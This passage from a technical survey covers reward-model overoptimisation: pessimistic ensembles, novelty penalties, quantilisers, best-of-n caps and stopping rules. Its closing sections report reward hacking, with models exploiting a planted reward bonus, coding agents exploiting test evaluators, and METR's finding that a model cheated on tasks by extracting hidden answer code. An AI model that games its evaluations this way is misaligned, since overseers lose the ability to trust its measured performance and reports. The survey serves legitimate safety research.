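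The formula also has an optimistic version. Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence in a Bayesian update, and averaging over an uncertain reward in that framework gives β · ln(average of e^(r/β)). For a normal distribution this is μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises a response's score. Someone who only wants the highest expected reward after the KL penalty should use the mean, because that objective is linear in the reward. The pessimistic formula makes a policy cautious because it includes an adversary, not merely because it accounts for uncertainty.

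Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which removes the need to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two settings have different purposes and need not be equal. Sharing β can give a very different λ from tuning it directly. Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, while the KL weight of 0.01 that they used with PPO would imply λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments to show which value is closer to right.

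Any such rule also depends on how well the distribution reflects the reward model's actual errors. Ordinary preference training makes the match worse by giving a near tie and an overwhelming preference the same label. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording how confident labelers are and scoring the model's predictions in a way that rewards calibration.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Novelty is another sign that a score may be unreliable, and measuring it takes only one reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a technique that gives game-playing agents a bonus for exploring, and turns the bonus into a penalty. The original technique trains a small network to predict the output of a fixed one, and gives the bonus wherever the prediction is poor, since poor predictions usually mean an unfamiliar situation.

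Their predictor learns to reproduce one of the reward model's internal layers on typical responses from the language model. For a new response, the squared difference between the predicted and actual values measures how unusual it is. Best-of-n then picks the response with the highest

learned reward − λ · prediction error

The predictor needs prompts and sampled responses but no human labels. It costs about as much to run as the reward model.

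Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions with checkable answers. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Responses chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
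|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Low novelty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On familiar problems, combining the reward with the pessimism penalty worked best and nearly removed the decline. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. Pessimism helped there mainly by overriding a reward model that was of little use, and a better reward model might have changed the ranking. It also mattered that the predictor learned to match an internal layer of the reward model. When it learned to match a random network instead, as in the original exploration technique, accuracy at n = 512 on GSM8K never exceeded 75%.

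Yu and colleagues argue that limits on distance from the reference policy are too conservative because they treat all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their own penalty only partly avoids this problem, because it measures how unusual a response is for the reward model, and an excellent response can be as unusual as one that exploits the model's errors.

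Tests for novelty and for ensemble disagreement detect different errors. An unusual response that every ensemble member overrates can still have a high prediction error, which marks it as novel. A padded summary may pass both tests, because padding is common in the data and every model scores it highly.

### Imitation as a form of pessimism

Developers often add a supervised loss to DPO so that the policy learns to imitate the preferred responses while it fits the comparisons. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) claim in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that adding this loss amounts to pessimism.

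Their example is a version of the earlier case in which nobody has compared response C, so DPO can fit the comparisons perfectly and still give C much of the probability. If labelers preferred A to B, adding a supervised loss on A prevents this, because that loss is lowest when A has all the probability.

The general argument starts from an adversary who picks a reward for each policy. The adversary minimises

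η · [ average reward of π − average reward of a baseline − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ] + misfit

where the misfit is the usual loss on the comparisons and η sets how much the adversary cares about making the policy look bad. The baseline is there because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The developer wants the policy that does best against this adversary.

Searching for that policy directly is impractical, so Liu and colleagues reverse the order. They choose the reward first and let the policy respond. For a given reward, the best policy π_r achieves an average reward, after the KL penalty, of β · ln Z. DPO's formula for the reward that a policy implies gives the baseline an average reward of β · ln(π_r/π₀), averaged over the baseline's responses, plus β · ln Z. When one subtracts the baseline's reward, β · ln Z cancels. Apart from a constant, what remains to be minimised is

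DPO loss + ηβ · average of −ln π(baseline response)

The method adds a supervised loss to DPO. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses, developers already use this combination. The supervised loss changes the direction of the update from each comparison, whereas changing β in DPO only rescales it. Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall relative to any policy the comparisons cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They also report better results than DPO when training two chat models.

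### When the order of the choices matters

Reversing the order is safe if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The rewards that a neural network can express do not generally form a convex set. Huang and colleagues show what can go wrong by reusing their example against DPO, in which a safe response has a reward of 0.5 and two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0. Only two reward functions are possible, and they differ in which rare response gets the 1.

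If neither rare response appears in the comparisons, both rewards fit equally well. A developer who picks the policy first, knowing that the adversary will then pick the reward, chooses the safe response, because the adversary can make either rare one worthless. But when the reward is picked first, the only candidates are the policies that suit one reward or the other, and with a small β each puts high probability on a rare response. The supervised loss can't distinguish between them, because they imitate the reference policy equally well.

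Adding the average of the two rewards to the set would solve the problem. That average assigns 0.5 to all three responses, so the matching policy gains no reward by favouring either rare response. A convex set of rewards always contains the average of any two of its members.

If the tie between policies is broken unfavourably, the method has at least a 6% chance of falling at least 1/16 short of a policy that always gives the safe response. More comparisons don't remove the shortfall, because the construction makes the rare responses rarer as the dataset grows. For larger β, the proven shortfall is smaller, but it shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

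The counterexample is artificial because it allows only two rewards, far fewer than a network can express, and its supervised loss imitates the reference policy instead of the preferred responses. It refutes the general guarantee for non-convex classes but does not show how often the supervised loss helps in practice.

### Pessimism without knowing where the data came from

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy. The guarantee for DPO with a supervised loss needs a known baseline that the data cover well. Developers often have neither. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including proprietary ones such as GPT-4, whose response probabilities outsiders can't see.

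For this case, Barla, Nevali and colleagues propose a method called PEPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). It divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains a low-rank adapter on each with a cautious version of DPO. In the theoretical analysis, this caution amounts to adding two imaginary comparisons that the winning response lost. A response that won 3 of 4 comparisons then counts as having won 3 of 6, while the win rate of one that won 300 of 400 hardly changes.

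PEPO then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to each response. Since DPO expresses reward through probabilities, this is a form of the minimum rule for ensembles. Suppose one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. Leaving aside a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, the minimums are 50%, 10% and 10%, which become 71%, 14% and 14% after rescaling. C ends up well below the 40% that the second policy gave it because the first gave it only 10%.

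Sampling can do this rescaling without listing every possible response, which would be infeasible. The system draws a response from one policy and keeps it with a probability equal to the minimum of the policies' probabilities for that response, divided by the probability under the policy it was drawn from. Otherwise it draws again. In the example it keeps 70% of draws, and it needs more tries when the policies disagree more. Barla and colleagues also use a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

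During training on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The comparison below is on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and uses each method's best pass.

| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

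The margins of error are 1 to 2 points. Barla and colleagues report that the advantage narrows when the responses come from the reference policy, as one would expect if the other methods do worse because they lack information about the data's source.

The guarantee has little bearing on language models. It covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the square root of the number of prompts and in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. With just 10 prompts, 10 responses and 95% confidence, the theorem also requires 35 policies, while the experiments worked well with two or three. Using more made results worse for two of the models, because each policy then learned from less data. No DPO-like method yet has a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the source of the data is unknown.

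A system trained with PEPO must run several policies for every answer. PEPO also does not produce a single model that a developer can train further, so it suits only the last stage of post-training.

### How much to subtract

Pessimism must be strong enough to remove the exploits without preventing all improvement. Suppose the opening example also includes the reference policy's usual summaries, estimated at 0.5 ± 0.01, and every margin is multiplied by a factor k. The unusual summaries have the highest lower bound if k is below about 0.44. The familiar summaries have the highest between 0.44 and 5, and above 5 the policy goes back to what it did before training. The range of good settings is wide here because the familiar summaries are well tested. If their margin were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the policy would return to the reference policy's summaries once k passed about 1.05.

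The novelty penalty shows a similar pattern. On GSM8K at n = 512, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy was about 71% with the learned reward alone and 72.5% when the penalty had a fifth of the total weight. Accuracy peaked at 81.0% when the penalty had four-fifths of the weight, then fell to 79.8% when it had all of it. Most of the benefit came from strong pessimism. However, GSM8K questions have correct answers that can be used to tune the weight, and most tasks that need a learned reward do not.

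Pessimism has one advantage over a KL penalty when the prompts change, because a system that chooses between responses can measure disagreement or novelty on each new prompt. If a summariser trained on Reddit posts receives a legal contract, the reward models may disagree about nearly every candidate summary, and the system can fall back on a typical response or decline to answer. This works only if the uncertainty measure remains reliable on contracts, which the developer has to test.

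Pessimism can also make a mistaken estimate permanent. If the policy avoids the unusual summaries, nobody compares them, and their margin never shrinks. A developer who can collect new comparisons should send the uncertain responses to labelers while keeping the released policy cautious. Barla and colleagues suggest using ensembles optimistically, to direct the search towards responses from which the model would learn most.

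All these methods consider only the rewards that are plausible given the comparisons. If labelers consistently prefer flattering answers, more comparisons will narrow the margins around the wrong reward. A more cautious method considers every reward that correlates with the learned one, but it rules out more policies.

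## Stopping short of the maximum: quantilisers, best-of-n and early stopping

Pessimism depends on a measure of uncertainty, which can miss errors that every reward model shares. A developer can instead limit the learned reward's influence on the final choice without estimating where its errors are. They can pick at random among high-scoring responses, draw only a limited number of candidates, or stop training before the learned reward reaches its maximum.

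### The quantiliser

A quantiliser ranks the responses in a base distribution by learned reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution can be the reference policy or a model of what people would do. With q = 0.01, each response in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely, and every other response has zero probability. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a paper for a 2016 workshop, as a safer alternative to maximising in powerful AI systems. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises her results.

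Her guarantee rests on the fact that no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Let c(y) be the harm from response y, which can be any number that is not negative. Then

Σ π · c ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀ · c

so the average harm is at most 1/q times the average under the base distribution. The learned reward does not appear in this argument, so the guarantee holds however wrong that reward is.

Suppose one response in a million from the reference policy is disastrous, and the reward model gives it the top score. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would produce that response with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, the probability would be 99.8% if the response scored 1 point above everything else. But the quantiliser's cap applies to each answer separately. A system that gives a million answers a day could produce about 100 disasters a day, compared with one under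 the reference policy, so the right q depends on how often people will use the system.

An agent that only has to do well enough could do so by building another agent that maximises. MIRI's announcement argues that the cap also guards against this, since a quantiliser will rarely build a maximiser if the base distribution rarely does. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, an essay on choosing q, warns that a quantiliser could still create a maximiser if it modifies itself or builds a successor.

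### In what sense the quantiliser is optimal

Suppose a developer requires that average harm never exceed 1/q times its level under the base policy, whatever the harm turns out to be. If one response is disastrous and all the others are harmless, the new policy can't make that response more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. Any response could be the disastrous one, so the same cap applies to all of them. A quantiliser gets the most learned reward possible under this cap by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring responses to the limit until no probability is left for the rest.

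A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work. Someone who knows only that the base policy's average loss is acceptable can't find a rule with a better guarantee, but additional knowledge often makes one possible. For example, if only long responses can be harmful, a length limit prevents the harm without holding back a rare, excellent short response.

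### Best-of-n has a matching cap

Best-of-n can return a response only if it draws that response, and the probability of drawing it at least once in n tries is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a quantiliser with q = 0.01, and the one-in-a-million disaster also has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being returned.

With the same cap, best-of-n selects a little less strongly than the quantiliser. The quantiliser's average pick scores higher than 99.5% of base responses, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100, because about 37% of best-of-100's picks come from outside the top 1%. Best-of-100 also stays closer to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats rather than 4.6 and a coverage coefficient of about 50 rather than 100.

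To get closer to a true quantiliser, a developer can draw 1,000 responses and pick at random from the best 10. The cap is still 100 (1,000/10), but this takes ten times as many samples. The commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n simpler and almost as good.

### Where the cap offers little protection

The cap on a harm's probability is a multiple of its probability under the reference policy, so the cap is useful only if that probability is below q. If the reference policy invents a detail in 5% of its summaries and the reward model scores those summaries higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can invent a detail every time.

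A common fault matters less if the reward model scores it low. In the earlier example of a summariser that invents details 90% of the time, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 fixed the fault but raised a 1-in-10,000 error on another prompt to 69%. Best-of-44 returns an accurate summary 99% of the time and keeps the rare error to at most 0.44%.

MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose half of the base policy's actions gain 100 and half lose 100, for reasons the learned reward doesn't capture. The base policy breaks even on average, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might pick only the losing actions. The guarantee permits this because it limits losses but doesn't preserve gains.

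Harm is harder to limit in long tasks, because the guarantee applies to each choice the quantiliser makes. If it chooses a whole plan at once, average harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q, but if it chooses each step separately, these factors can multiply. For example, if a harmful plan has ten steps and the base policy takes each one 10% of the time, it completes the plan once in 10 billion attempts. Quantilising every step with q = 0.1 could make the plan certain.

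Choosing among whole plans avoids this but gives up much of the improvement. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent, normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1. Using best-of-100 at every step raises the total score by about 25 on average, but the cap for the whole plan is 100¹⁰. Drawing 100 complete plans and keeping the best raises the total by only about 8 on average, with a cap of 100.

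The multiplication is harmless if each step causes separate harm and the harms simply add up. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to tasks where actions affect later situations, by treating the unknown harm as a penalty on individual states. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm. But this approach can't account for harm that arises only from a combination of steps, as in the ten-step plan. *Soft optimization* proposes choosing steps one at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, so that the finished plans follow the same distribution as a whole-plan quantiliser's. The planner then has to estimate how each step changes the prospects of the complete plan.

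Finally, a quantiliser can't reach a goal that the base policy never reaches. If one base response in a billion is brilliant, q = 0.01 raises its probability to at most one in 10 million. To make that response the usual answer, the developer would have to let probabilities rise by a factor of several hundred million, which could also make a one-in-a-million disaster the usual answer. The forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* gives the example of curing cancer, which would require actions outside the base distribution, where the guarantee no longer applies. A developer could add unusual actions to the base distribution, but would then need to know how harmful the new distribution is on average.

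### Choosing q from a measured error

The guarantee says nothing about which q to use, because the developer rarely knows how much harm is acceptable. *Soft optimization* suggests setting q from the reward model's error on held-out data. The size of the error on each response is never negative, so the cap applies to it too. If the average error under the base distribution is at most k, the average under the quantiliser is at most k/q, and therefore

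average true reward ≥ average learned reward − k/q

For example, suppose the learned reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. The top fraction q then has an average learned reward of 1 − q/2 and a guaranteed true reward of 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k).

| q | Guaranteed true reward, k = 0.005 | Guaranteed true reward, k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.45 |
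| 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | None |

When k is 0.005, selecting from the top 1% gives no better guarantee than not selecting at all. Overestimating the error, on the other hand, leads to too little optimisation. A developer whose true k is 0.005 but who can prove only that it is below 0.05 would choose q = 0.32 instead of 0.1. *Soft optimization* acknowledges that the method permits strong optimisation only when the true reward is known very reliably, and that people will be tempted to bypass the method.

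The highest scores are often the least reliable, so a developer might also want to exclude them. Quantilisers keep them because the theorem assumes only a limit on average error. *Soft optimization* considers a different limit, based on how much probability the developer assigns to the true reward. Under that limit, the best policy sometimes excludes the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy. This is consistent with the earlier example of errors with unequal spreads, where a moderately high score was the best choice.

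### Why best-of-n can get worse as n grows

A larger n gives best-of-n more candidates but also loosens its cap. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how these effects balance. (Audrey Huang also led the work on χPO.) Let ε be the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses to a prompt, and let C be the coverage coefficient of some better policy π*. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most

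C/n + ε · √n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The part C/n shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as those from π*.

The ε · √n term grows because more draws make rarer errors likely to turn up, and rarer errors can be larger. If ε = 0.01, the mean squared error is 0.0001, so the reward model could overrate 1% of responses by 0.1, or one response in 10,000 by 1. In the first case, best-of-100 has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated response, and loses up to about 0.06 on average. In the second, best-of-10,000 has about the same chance and loses up to about 0.63 on average, so the worst-case loss is ten times larger with 100 times as many draws.

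If C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.23 at n = 10, falls to 0.11 at about n = 54, and rises to 0.32 at n = 1,000. Huang and colleagues also show that no method using only the reference policy and this reward model can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than ε · √C, which is about 0.014 here. In general, best-of-n may not reach that limit, because even with the best n, its shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that means a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

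Best-of-n comes close to the limit when the largest ratio of a response's probability under π* to its probability under the reference policy is close to the average ratio, C. A suitable n then gives a shortfall of about ε · √C, apart from a logarithm. This condition holds for questions with right and wrong answers. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are correct, a policy that gives only those answers makes each of them exactly 10 times as likely, so the largest and average ratios are both 10. For tasks with finer degrees of quality, the largest ratio can be far greater than the average.

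### Pessimism at the time of use

In best-of-n, the same number controls how many candidates the system examines and how strongly it selects. *Inference-time pessimism*, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, controls these separately. It samples from the policy that is best under a chi-squared penalty, without any training:

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, r̂(y) − λ) / β

Here λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of draws, accepting each with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and returns the first it accepts.

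Suppose half of the reference policy's responses score 0.2, 49% score 0.6, and 1% are exploits that score 1. With β = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.21. The algorithm rejects every response that scores 0.2, accepts about half of those that score 0.6, and accepts every exploit. Exploits then make up about 4% of its answers, however large N is. After estimating the threshold, the algorithm needs about four draws per answer. Best-of-100 returns an exploit 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always does.

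The algorithm also limits how much more likely any response can become, to a factor of about 1/β when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This cap keeps computation low. The number of draws needed is proportional to 1/β, apart from a logarithmic factor, and 1/β is 10 when β = 0.1. Sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way could take about 22,000 draws, because that policy can make a rare response e¹⁰ times as likely.

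Its guarantee has the same form as that for χPO, and with the right β it reaches the limit of about ε · √C. Once N is large enough, more computation cannot reduce true reward below the guaranteed level, though true reward can still fall somewhat if it starts above that level. Choosing the right β is as hard as it is for χPO, but the harm from a bad choice does not grow with the computing budget.

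Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on questions with checkable answers. For each question, they generated 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini, the model that wrote the responses. Best-of-n used 8,192 draws. The pessimistic algorithm had the same budget and used the best β the team found.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
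|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 for MATH, so the only large and clear difference is with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. The comparison also favours the pessimistic algorithm, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed n at a value where best-of-n may be past its peak. They suspect that the methods perform similarly because answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and best-of-n should be close to optimal in that case. They expect a larger difference on tasks such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this. The evidence so far supports the algorithm mainly as protection against choosing too large an n with a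 poor reward model.

### The geometry of a decline

Training changes a policy gradually, and true reward can fall along the way even if the learned reward stays the same. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this geometrically for agents that act over many steps. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation (its occupancy measure). The possible points fill a shape with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A policy's average reward is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in which a policy's average reward rises fastest.

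Suppose a walker wants to go north but has a compass that points north-east. Distance north is the true reward, and distance north-east is the proxy. In open ground, each metre walked north-east takes the walker 0.71 metres north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. Following the wall east-south-east still gains 0.38 metres north-east per metre, so an optimiser keeps going, but each metre now takes the walker 0.38 metres south.

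In this picture, optimisation starts inside the shape. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise until the path meets a side, which corresponds to the wall. The path then turns, and the true reward may rise or fall. With each turn, the proxy rises less per unit of distance and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. A small angle makes a decline less likely.

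To see how often true reward declines, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, cliffs and random networks of states. They paired random true rewards with proxies made by mixing the true reward with another random reward, then optimised each proxy to varying degrees. In 19.3% of experiments, true reward rose and then fell. In most of the others, there was no decline for a limit on optimisation to prevent. The percentage depends on how the team chose the environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for language models. But the experiments show that true reward can decline without a neural network or a flawed training algorithm.

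### A rule for stopping before the decline

In the first version of the paper, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) turned this geometry into a stopping rule. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ · length of the proxy's reward vector

The length only adjusts for the proxy's scale, so we can use a proxy of length 1. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, proxy reward rises by cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward may point up to θ away from the proxy, so its angle to the step is at most φ + θ. True reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently, if cos φ < sin θ.

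For the walker, θ is 45 degrees, so sin θ is 0.71. The first stretch gains 1 metre of proxy for every metre walked, which is above this threshold. Following the wall would gain only 0.38, so the walker stops on reaching it. If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case over all true rewards within the angle θ of the proxy.

But stopping can lose true reward. The rule would also stop a walker who wanted to go east, because east is 45 degrees from north-east too, even though following the wall would have taken that walker 0.92 metres east for every metre walked. Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to their environments and found that it prevented the decline in every run but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to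 the true reward.

They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The rule also depends on a correct value for the angle θ. If the true angle is larger than the developer assumed, the policy can do as badly as one trained without stopping; if it is smaller, training stops earlier than necessary. A developer can estimate the angle from trustworthy judgements of true reward, such as experts'. In a large system, measuring how far the policy has moved is difficult, because estimates of how often it reaches each situation are noisy and require a lot of computation.

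### Finding the stopping point in practice

Developers who train language models usually don't have an upper limit on that angle, but they can look for the peak directly. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted show how precisely developers need to locate it. The following figures come from the formulas for those curves and hold for any a and b.

| KL divergence at the stopping point, relative to the peak | Share of maximum gain, best-of-n | Share of maximum gain, reinforcement learning |
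|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping too early therefore does less harm than stopping too late, and a developer who stops within a factor of two of the peak keeps most of the gain.

A KL budget is the easiest way to decide when to stop optimising, because the developer can calculate the divergence during training without new labels. The developer usually sets the budget from an earlier run in which people judged the results. It can become wrong if the reward model, the training algorithm or the prompts change. A budget also fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can exploit them with almost no divergence.

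A second reward model, trained on comparisons held back from the first, can estimate the policy's quality at every checkpoint. The developer stops training when the second model's score peaks. Holding back half of the comparisons lowers the first model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, at the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured. The larger problem is that the two models can share biases, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. The second model also loses its independence if the developer uses it to choose among many training runs, because the chosen run will tend to be one that it scores too highly.

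Human checks avoid the reward models' errors, but they are slow and noisy. To detect a fall in win rate from 55% to 52% with reasonable confidence, a developer needs about 2,200 judgements of each checkpoint. Even a sample of that size has about an 80% chance of missing a disastrous response that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Judges can also share the original labelers' biases, so they should be able to check the answers carefully and have more time than the labelers had.

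These methods work better together. A developer can save a checkpoint each time the KL divergence doubles, say at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats, and have people compare only those. If the fitted curves hold and the peak lies in this range, the best checkpoint has at least 96% of the maximum gain. The second reward model can give an early warning between human checks. The largest divergence that people have approved can be the budget for similar runs.

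Any stopping point chosen this way is right only on average, because true reward may already have fallen on some prompts while the average is still rising. Huang and colleagues note that finding the right n for each prompt may be impossible. With best-of-n, a developer can at least use fewer draws on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

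## When something searches for the reward's errors: capable policies, attackers and worst-case training

A more capable policy might find errors in the reward sooner, so its training may need to stop earlier than a weaker policy's would. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. An attacker looks for errors deliberately, by choosing the prompts or corrupting the comparisons. A designer can also take the adversary's role, by training the policy to do well under the least favourable true reward consistent with the evidence. Researchers call all of these cases adversarial, but they need different defences.

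### Do more capable policies exploit more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policy networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those cases, the fall was sudden and came with a new kind of behaviour, a change they called a phase transition.

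In the traffic task, small networks let the automated car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Beyond a certain size, the networks learned to block the slip road, the exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied. In the pandemic task, the flawed reward ignored political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see many infections, which kept both illness and average restrictions low but would have been unpopular. The insulin result was gradual. Larger networks reduced the health risk that the reward measured, but used so much insulin that the patient paid more overall. (Low cost was the true goal here, the reverse of the later version.)

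Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Longer training on Riverraid raised true reward at first, then lowered it. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same, so a developer watching only the flawed reward would have had no warning.

Four of the nine rewards caused no such decline. One of these four rewarded a Riverraid pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also scored more points in the game because they flew further. Most of the five rewards that did cause a decline still correlated positively with the true reward, even on the behaviour of the trained policies.

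Pan and colleagues also tested whether distance from a trusted policy could identify harmful policies. For each of five problems, they measured how often the average distance ranked a harmful policy above an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 89% in one traffic problem, but only 53% when the flawed reward was average speed and 45% in the pandemic task. Every measure they tried scored below 60% on at least one problem. These figures are rough, since each problem had only 10 to 23 policies, but they are a reason not to treat distance as a measure of harm.

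Gao and colleagues, by contrast, saw little change in overoptimisation when they made the policy five times as large. The result was similar with a much larger reward model. The bigger policy also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

Several differences could reconcile the two results. Gao's two policies differed fivefold in size, which may be too little to cross a threshold that lies somewhere in Pan's range of 100-fold or more. Pan's networks also started with no skills, so a small one may have been unable to learn the exploit. Both of Gao's policies could already write long or flattering answers, and could exploit the reward just by doing so more often. Finally, Pan and colleagues compared policies at the end of training, while Gao and colleagues followed each policy as its KL divergence grew.

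Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the Bayesian view of RLHF. If training mainly updates the reference policy on evidence from the reward, a larger policy may be a better model of the human answers it learned from without searching the reward any harder. Parameter count would then be a poor measure of a policy's ability to find errors in the reward.

### Reasoning, reinforcement learning and exploits

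A more direct test is to plant an error in a reward model and see which policies exploit it first. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) did this with 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. A Skywork reward model scored their responses, and any response containing the word "absolutely" received a bonus of half a standard deviation. Models that reasoned before answering began to exploit the bonus sooner than models that answered directly, but by the end of 100 training steps, both kinds used the word in nearly every response. This difference in timing matters to a developer who stops training after a fixed number of steps.

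The effect on natural errors was less consistent. Reasoning models did not necessarily exploit length more, and they used fewer bullet lists, but they wrote more bait to keep users talking.

Most other recent evidence comes from coding and tool use, where programs score the work. These scores are not learned rewards, but they show how readily models exploit a flawed score. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), exploits appeared only in models above a certain size. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended training with exploit rates of 45% to 50%. Visible exploits also appeared only in models that probes showed had learned how the flawed evaluator worked. Training to follow instructions seemed to strengthen this knowledge, while safety behaviour partly kept the models from using it. A low exploit rate is therefore weak evidence that a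 model doesn't know how to exploit its evaluator.

Reinforcement learning may affect reward hacking more than model size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks. R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks at a substantially higher rate. One pair of models can't fully isolate the cause, but the difference wasn't due to the tasks.

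*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend. It gave coding agents one set of tests they could see and held back another. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, and this gap shrank, but did not disappear, as general ability rose.

Greater capability can reduce exploitation by making it easier to do the task as intended. For example, a model that can write the whole program can pass the tests without exploiting them. This benefit may not carry over to learned rewards, because a reward model can score an exploit above every good response.

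### When exploits distort the measurement

Exploits can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

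| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect this rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

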